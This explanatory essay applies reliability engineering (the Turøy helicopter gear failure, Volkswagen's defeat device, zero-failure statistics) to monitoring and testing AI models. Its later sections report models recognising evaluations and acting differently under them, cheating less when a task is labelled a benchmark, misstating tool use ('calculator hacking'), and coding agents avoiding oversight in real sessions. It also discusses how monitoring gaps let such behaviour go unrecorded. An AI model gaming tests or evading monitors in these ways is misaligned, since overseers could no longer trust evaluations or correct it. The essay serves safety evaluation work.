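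Monitors that rely on different evidence are less likely to fail together. An operator might combine a probe, a judge model from another company and a count of the agent's actions, much as engineers check a pressure reading against temperature and flow. The operator can then seed known attacks and measure how often the monitors miss the same ones. If two monitors each miss 10% of 400 seeded attacks, both would miss about 4 of the same attacks if their errors were independent, but about 22 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

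## Failures too rare to learn from

Operators can only seed attacks of kinds someone already knows about. A monitor trained on past failures has the same limitation, because it learns what earlier failures looked like. The worst failures may have few or no past examples.

Suppose a plant tests a new monitor on records of five gearbox failures not used in its training, and it catches all five. A monitor with a true detection rate of only 55% would still do this about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the test gives 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 55%. Catching 50 out of 50 would raise that lower bound to 94%. Training on a handful of failures is also risky, because the monitor may learn a coincidence, such as that every failed gearbox came from the same workshop.

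Good maintenance worsens the shortage of failure data. A technician who replaces a bearing at the first sign of trouble prevents a breakdown, but nobody learns how long the bearing would have lasted or what its final weeks would have looked like. The plant collects many records of early signs and repairs, but almost none that continue to a failure.

AI developers also remove the failures they could learn from. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) notes that many newly trained models frequently produce undesirable outputs, and that developers make these outputs unlikely through further training and guardrails. The failures that remain are too rare to show up during that work.

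### The gear that broke over Turøy

On April 29, 2016, an Airbus EC 225 LP Super Puma helicopter was carrying 11 oil workers and two crew from a North Sea platform to Bergen, Norway. It had been flying level at 2,000 feet for about a minute when its main rotor came off. The helicopter hit a small island near Turøy, killing everyone on board. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) traces the crash to one gear in the main gearbox, which connects the engines to the rotor.

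In one stage of that gearbox, eight planet gears circle a central gear inside a toothed ring. Each planet gear turns on rollers, which run along a track on the gear's inner surface. The gear failed in four steps:

1. A microscopic pit formed on the track. The board thinks debris probably scratched a roller, which then damaged the track, but it found no scratched roller.
2. As the rollers passed over the pit, a crack grew from it at a shallow angle into the hardened surface layer.
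3. Such cracks usually turn back to the surface, and flakes of metal break off. Three patches did flake, but they shed only 28 square millimetres of metal in total, and the main crack went deeper.
4. The crack turned towards the gear's teeth and split the rim. The gearbox jammed and broke apart, and the rotor pulled free.

The helicopter had several defences against a failing gearbox, and none gave a warning.

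| Check | What it could detect | Why it gave no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration monitoring in flight | Deterioration in many rotating parts | It was poor at detecting damage to planet gear bearings, and the data show no abnormal trend |
| Magnetic plugs in the oil, linked to a cockpit warning | Steel particles that bridge a gap of 2.28 mm | The system detected only 12% of particles from this part of the gearbox |
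| Visual checks of the plugs every 50 flight hours | Smaller amounts of metal on the plugs | Six checks found nothing, the last about 15 flight hours before the crash |
| Inspection of the oil filter | Particles carried by the oil | The last one was 164 flight hours before the crash, and the oil cooler trapped some particles before they reached the filter |
| Workshop inspection of the gears | Visible damage | It took place 260 flight hours before the crash, probably before the pit formed |

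The board found no fault in the plugs or lapses in checking them. The design worked only if a damaged bearing shed plenty of metal well before it broke. Maintenance staff had to remove a gearbox once they collected 50 square millimetres of particles. If the plugs caught 12%, the gear would have had to shed about 417 square millimetres to reach that limit, 15 times as much as it did. A single large flake would also have been enough, but only if a plug had caught it. Checking the plugs more often would probably have made little difference.

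The workshop inspection followed a road accident in which the gearbox fell off a truck. Airbus Helicopters took the gears out and found nothing wrong with them, so the board assumes that the crack developed within the next 260 flight hours. After a two-year investigation, it could not establish the shortest time the crack might have taken, so nobody knows how long the warning interval was, or whether there was a usable one.

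### What the scrapped gears could have shown

A similar helicopter had crashed off Scotland in 2009 after the same type of gear broke. A plug had caught a particle 36 flying hours before the crash, but nobody opened the gearbox because of a misunderstanding. Searchers never found the piece of gear where the crack began. Airbus Helicopters and EASA, the European aviation regulator, responded mainly by making particles easier to catch and tightening the inspections.

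That response suited a gear that sheds metal before it breaks. The investigators of the 2009 crash had also mentioned that a crack might spread undetected beneath the surface, but this possibility received less attention. EASA's *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, a statement on the Turøy findings, said it was important to consider the earlier actions in light of what people knew at the time. This is a reasonable defence, but more evidence was available than anyone used.

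Few of these planet gears reached their intended service life, because workshops rejected them for dents, corrosion or pits. As far as Accident Investigation Board Norway could establish, Airbus Helicopters did not cut open any of the scrapped gears between the two crashes to look for hidden cracks. After the second crash, the company examined nearly 500 gears and found dents or tiny pits on almost all of them. Two companies supplied the bearings, and both gears that broke had the type whose contact stress was 16% or 28% higher, depending on the calculation. Replacing worn gears early had prevented failures, but engineers could have learned something about how failures began by examining the gears they replaced.

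An AI operator can learn from near misses in a similar way. When a monitor blocks a response or a person stops an agent, staff can save the case and investigate what caused the failure and how far it would have gone. If they only count such cases, they lose most of that information.

Norway and the United Kingdom grounded the helicopters for all but search and rescue within two weeks of the Turøy crash, and EASA followed about a month after it. EASA lifted its ban in October 2016 and the two countries in July 2017. Airbus Helicopters withdrew the more heavily stressed bearings and cut the service life of the other gears from 1,650 to 1,100 flight hours. Crews now had to check for particles at least every 10 flight hours, and a new type of plug raised the share of particles caught from 12% to 50%.

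The company estimated the remaining risk of an undetected gear fracture at 4.3 per billion flight hours. The board objected that this estimate drew on experience with an older model with a different gearbox. Without that experience, the estimate would be 28 per billion, more than six times as high. When failures are this rare, deciding which records are relevant can change the estimate more than any new measurement.

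### What zero failures can prove

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a failure rate when no failures have occurred. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore:

p ≤ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. A system with 100 million uses a day could fail 30,000 times a day and still be consistent with that result. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show it. To show that the system fails at most once a day on average, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure.

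Showing that a system meets even a much less demanding target, 99.999% reliability, takes 300,000 trials without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of model runs needed for a tight estimate at such levels as prohibitively large.

Production traffic offers far more trials. If a monitor with detection rate d watches n uses and finds no failures, the bound becomes:

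p ≤ 3/(n × d)

With 100 million uses a day and a detection rate of 50%, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/50,000,000, or 6 in 100 million. This is 5,000 times tighter than the bound from 10,000 tests, and the operator could use it to rule out more than about six failures a day.

However, this bound holds only if the monitor would also catch 50% of failures of a kind nobody has yet seen. If it would catch only 12%, the share of particles the magnetic plugs caught, the bound rises to 25 in 100 million. At 0.1% the bound is 3,000 in 100 million, and if the monitor can't recognise the failure at all, there is no bound. An operator can therefore use seeded faults to give a bound for each known type of failure, but should not present it as a bound on all failures.

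The trials must also resemble real use. If testers write 10,000 prompts in English about office work, the bound applies to prompts of that kind and doesn't cover a medical question in Norwegian.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software met such a standard.

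Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about how often a program fails, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without a failure. Under the authors' mathematical version of having no opinion, the chance that it runs for another t hours without a failure is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 10% chance of another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of a billion more, the tester must first see a billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

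Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns. In data from one command and control system, the average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Testers first find the faults that cause errors often, and in some large systems about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a corrected program, like a retrained AI model, needs its own long run without failures.

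A good development method is weak evidence too. If n earlier products of the same method all succeeded, and the tester again began with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Combining this record with test results gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the combination would not be enough for the most demanding requirements.

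Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject nearly 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They write that their basic message still holds, although fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. With so many trials, the main doubt is whether the test itself is right. The same doubt applies to AI, where testers can run millions of prompts, but a grader that doesn't recognise a certain failure will mark it as a pass every time. Littlewood and Strigini add that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and they reject the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

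### Forecasts from near failures

A count of zero failures doesn't show how close each trial came to failing. A language model's responses vary, so a prompt that produced a harmless response in a test might produce a harmful one once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of a harmful response the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that a small test would not show.

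They first estimate the elicitation probability p for each prompt in a test set and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer prompts. The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three families of curve. The researchers assume the Gumbel family, for which the points lie close to a straight line.

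A straight line on this plot means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Riskiest prompt among | −ln p | Chance of a harmful response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |

A tester who took one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful output, but a service that receives 100,000 prompts is forecast to get one that elicits harmful output about one time in seven.

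In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Extreme-value forecasts, made from 100 to 1,000 requests, estimated the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. They were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The extreme-value forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from the simpler method were too low 72% of the time.

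Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other response that would give the same help. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

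They also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not. Developers most need forecasts for those questions.

Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment. This could provide an early sign of rare failures that otherwise have none, much as vibration does for a failing bearing. But their forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, and they tested the forecasts only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set.

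### Where the forecasts fail

The forecasts can be badly wrong even when the test prompts and the later ones come from the same population. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts labeled toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of more than 60.

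They explain that a forecast can be far too low when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one attack. The Turøy gear is a similar case, because experience with bearings that shed metal was a poor guide to one that cracked beneath the surface.

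*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the elicitation probabilities themselves with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples responses from it, and weights each harmful response according to how much less likely the original model is to write it. For example, if half the unsafe version's responses are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate of harmful responses is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

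The same paper shows how much testing a single response per prompt can miss. When researchers took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests. Rewording a request could also change the result. For one request to another model, Phi-4, the chance of a harmful response rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to the next user who asks for the same thing.

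This method requires access to the model's weights, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only prompts and responses. The researchers keep the prompts in a set that produce the worst responses, generate similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10% of prompts, and 20% of the final set fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long responses. These rates apply to artificial prompts assembled from a mathematical distribution, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use.

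All these methods can miss unexpected kinds of failure. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, an online post, also uses an altered model to estimate rare behaviour. A commenter objected that if the altered model tends to produce one insult, the estimate can leave out a different insult that the original model might use. Underestimates like this are more dangerous than overestimates, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise them more heavily.

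### Millions of copies of one model

The gears in two helicopter gearboxes of the same design pit and wear differently, so one gearbox can fail while the other keeps working. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, which makes rare faults easier to find. Suppose a fault appears once in 100 million requests. Someone who makes 100 requests a day would see it about once in 2,700 years, but it would appear about once a day in a service that handles 100 million requests a day. If operators notice the fault and can correct it, they can update every copy they run without inspecting each one.

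But every copy also has the same faults, so a single cause can make them all fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which had an excellent record across very many copies. The switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until January 1990, when a fault in their shared software caused a large outage.

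An average failure rate can hide the danger of many machines failing at once. Suppose 1,000 machines each fail on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and a repair crew can cope. If a shared cause makes them all fail on the same day, the average is still one a day, but the crew faces 1,000 failures at once about every 2.7 years.

Shared causes also weaken the rule of three. A month without failures gives 30,000 machine-days, which suggests an upper bound of one failure per 10,000 machine-days. But if a cause affects every machine on the same day, the month contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 3/30, or one day in ten. For an AI service, such a cause might be a jailbreak that spreads online, or a web page that thousands of agents read on the same morning. A hundred million uses in one day provide strong evidence about faults that depend on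 a user's chance choice of words, but very little about faults that depend on conditions that change from day to day.

### Choosing a defence without a warning

Under the maintenance decision logic, a dangerous failure that no check can catch in time calls for redesign. Redesign can be slow and expensive, so an overseer also has to consider what other defences can achieve.

Targeted adversarial tests can find a fault that random sampling would take millions of prompts to reach. However, Jones and colleagues point out that such tests can also turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. A successful attack gives developers a fault to fix, but testers can't use an unsuccessful search to calculate a rule-of-three bound on the failure rate, because they did not draw their prompts from real use.

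Testers should also attack the monitor. The test programme that produced the 12% figure for the helicopter's plugs began after the 2009 crash, but nobody fully understood how particles moved through the oil system until after the Turøy crash. If people had known earlier how little the plugs caught, they would have had less reason to rely on them, even if nobody had predicted the crack.

Limits on what a system may do work even when no one knows what the fault is. If an agent can pay out at most $500, an unforeseen fault can't make it pay out $50,000. The limit has to cover all copies together, since a million copies that each wrongly paid $500 would lose $500 million. Limits also make a system less useful, and they do little when the harm comes from the information the model gives.

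Redundancy helps if the backup fails for different reasons. The helicopter's eight planet gears offered no redundancy, since a break in any one of them could jam the gearbox. A second copy of an AI model is also a poor backup, and even a separately built system may fail on the same inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two systems fails on a random 10% of those and on no others. Each system then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million. Because only the hard inputs cause failures, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000.

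In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini nevertheless find clear evidence that using different versions of a program brings some increase in reliability over using a single one. The gain should be larger when the second system does a simpler job in a different way. For example, an ordinary program can check each payment an agent proposes against the original order, and a persuasive message that fools the agent would not affect the program.

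After the Turøy helicopter crash, Accident Investigation Board Norway recommended a design rule that no failure inside a main gearbox should lead to a catastrophe. It doubted that any warning system could make up for a design in which one broken gear brings down the helicopter. The equivalent for AI is to arrange the work so that no single response can cause severe harm, for instance by requiring a person to approve the final step.

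Developers might also redesign a model to make its failures easier to predict. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make the extreme-value forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But when they left out a safeguard in the training, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have tested the idea only on models with up to 8 billion parameters and on narrow measures of risk. For a severe failure that may give no warning, limiting what the system can do is a safer first choice, because the limits still work if the forecast is wrong.

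## When the system under test can recognise the test

A common fault can be as hard to find as a rare one if it disappears whenever someone runs a test. Maintenance engineers seldom have to consider this. A technician who attaches an accelerometer to a pump can assume that a pitted bearing knocks as hard as it did the day before, because the bearing cannot react to being measured. But designers can write software that makes a machine behave differently during a test.

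### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators approve new car models partly on the results of a laboratory test. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers like a large treadmill, and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The fixed pattern allows a fair comparison between cars, but it also makes the test different from ordinary driving. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with what regulators call a defeat device, software that responded to the test conditions and kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, low during the test. The same cars emitted far more on the road.

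The study that led to its discovery began because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions (CAFEE, 2019). In spring 2013 researchers at CAFEE, the university centre that did the tests, drove three diesel cars on set routes in California. They measured the exhaust during the drives with a portable system (West Virginia University, 2014). ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, and that two of the three were also tested on a dynamometer.

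One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW X5, averaged at or below the limit, as CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* reports. The BMW's result makes it unlikely that the portable equipment, or road driving in itself, caused the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

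Some gap between road and laboratory results is normal. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder, one of the university's researchers, said of a later study that a three- to fourfold difference would not be surprising. The road results therefore gave regulators a reason to investigate but did not prove cheating. The researchers submitted their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen engineers admitted using a defeat device in September 2015. US authorities accused the company of fitting such devices to half a million cars, according to ICCT.

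More frequent laboratory tests would not have helped, because repeating a test is useful only if each run has some chance of detecting the fault.

Regulators needed a different kind of test, and Europe was already preparing one. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars. Most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a working group that was adding road tests to the approval process. The European Union has required road tests for new car models since September 2017. A road test is still a periodic inspection, because it happens on a chosen date with instruments fitted to the car, but the car is doing its normal work.

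### How often AI models recognise a test

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish an evaluation from real use. A model may have this ability without mentioning it in its reasoning or acting on it, so an overseer has to measure separately whether the model can recognise a test, whether it says so, and whether it behaves differently as a result.

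To measure how well models recognise tests, Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from, and calculated how often the model would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest in that family. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

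These scores show what models can do when asked, but models mention tests much less often on their own. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. A probe on each model's activations separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised the test. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the response would mention a test.

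An overseer who counted only explicit remarks could therefore miss much of a model's awareness that it is being tested. But the probe may overstate that awareness, because test questions also differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, and a model can represent those differences without connecting them to a test.

Anthropic's audits of its own models also look for cases where recognising the test affects a decision. An investigator with access to a model's internal workings reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports, from the company's documentation, that the judge found awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether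 these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

### How recognition changes the results

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 had an opportunity to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task environment.

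Researchers can also intervene inside a model. According to an Anthropic report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the company suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes testing from conversation. Misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's audits then rose moderately, and the model mentioned tests less often. Random changes to the model had much smaller effects, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The results suggest that the ordinary audit had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

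OpenAI found the opposite pattern in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, while telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

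An evaluation can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in service, and an overseer can't correct every score in the same direction. A changing rate of recognition causes a further problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it does not recognise a test and 1% when it does. If it recognises 80% of test tasks, the evaluation reports:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.8%

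If the next version recognises 95% of them, the result falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%. The score improves by a third, although the model would behave no better in real use.

Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an independent evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output contained so many remarks that it was being tested.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

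OpenAI has developed an AI counterpart to the road test, called deployment simulation, which it announced in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The full method and results are in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has four steps:

1. Staff take a random sample of messages that users sent to an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
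2. The candidate model, which the company has not yet released, writes the next response.
3. Another model grades the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit searches for new kinds.
4. After release, the same graders check the new model's production traffic, so that staff can compare the forecast with what happened.

If the graders find 25 hateful responses in 100,000 replayed conversations, the forecast is 25 per 100,000 in service.

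This is an inspection because staff choose when to run it, control the inputs and score the responses before any user sees them. But the inputs come from real use. An engineer could similarly record the changing load on a working pump and reproduce it on a test rig with a new pump. The method lets the overseer stop a release before it reaches users, whereas live monitoring can start only after at least some users have received the new model.

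The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and included only people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from software developers' own products, so the results don't cover everything people do with these models.

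OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but only the first set, registered on March 6, 2026, preceded the model's release. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the live results used for the comparison until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind to the outcome. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

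### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest question for a developer is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test set made from real prompts that had led models to misbehave. Across the three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%).

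With only 13 cases, a few results can change the comparison a lot. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. The test found none from any model, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. When the researchers also included the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

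Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The table gives five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including the worst. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
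| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can currently rely on the method.

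Under the scoring rule the researchers had registered, the simulation also did no better overall than a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better on large changes, with the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That advantage is useful because developers most need to anticipate large changes. But the researchers selected those categories after seeing the outcome, and a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change.

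To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Users' requests were the same in both cases, so any difference from the live rates had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced the production system perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The flaws probably arose because the simulation and the live service used different software to generate responses, a mismatch the researchers say they have since corrected.

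Changes in use are harder to remove. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Even so, a single inspection before release can't establish a rate that will hold for months, and the researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations available.

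### Whether the simulation looks like a test

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked it whether a conversation came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search its chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for any reasoning about oversight.

| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Traditional evaluations |
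|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The difference from traditional evaluations was very large, and much of it came from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Models mentioned tests slightly less often in simulation than in real use. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, one participant suggested that this was because models tend to mention tests when a tool fails unexpectedly, which happens more outside simulation.

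These results come from the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. Before a release, a new model continues conversations begun by an older one. Li and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether a conversation was a test depended partly on which model had written it. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect. The effect may be smaller between two models from the same company, but OpenAI's awareness figures don't measure this.

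### Tools that change the outside world

A chat response needs only the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and databases. Those files and websites may have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the tools' replies. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. The simulating model received the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra information, and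 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

A convincing simulation may still produce inaccurate forecasts. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the researchers give forecasts but no live rates to compare them with. The method also replays only one turn, so it can miss failures that develop over a long task. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI recommended that evaluations match the length of real work as well as its content.

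### What traditional evaluations still do better

Williams and colleagues would keep traditional evaluations, which they regard as crucial for rare and severe risks. OpenAI puts the limit of its simulation at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million. A tester who suspects that a model might help someone make a weapon can ask it for that help directly, without waiting for such a request to turn up in a random sample.

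Replaying old conversations also doesn't test a model's new abilities. If a new model can operate a bank account and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no requests to do so. Testers have to write those situations themselves, and the model may recognise them as tests.

The university researchers could expose Volkswagen because they could obtain cars and drive them on public roads, but outsiders cannot see an AI company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried making forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing, but too weak for an outside evaluator to contradict a company with much confidence.

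### Whether live monitoring escapes the problem

A live monitor measures real requests that have consequences, so nobody has to make a test convincing. But a system can still respond to signs of monitoring, or mistake real use for a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, often because a user was informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of real cases, which would be 1,200 a day for a system producing a million responses daily.

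There is also evidence of agents avoiding oversight in service. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This supports monitoring, since the researchers found these cases by reading records of real use, but it also means their count may be too low.

If a system behaves differently when monitored, this does less harm when the monitor covers all of its work all the time, because the recorded behaviour is also the behaviour users get. The danger comes from gaps in coverage, such as the time between a monitor's breakdown and the next test that reveals it. If a system behaved worse whenever its monitor was off, the extra harm would go unrecorded. The same problem arises if an operator reads only some sessions and the system can tell which ones. The operator can reduce this risk by waiting until sessions have ended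 and then choosing at random which to read.

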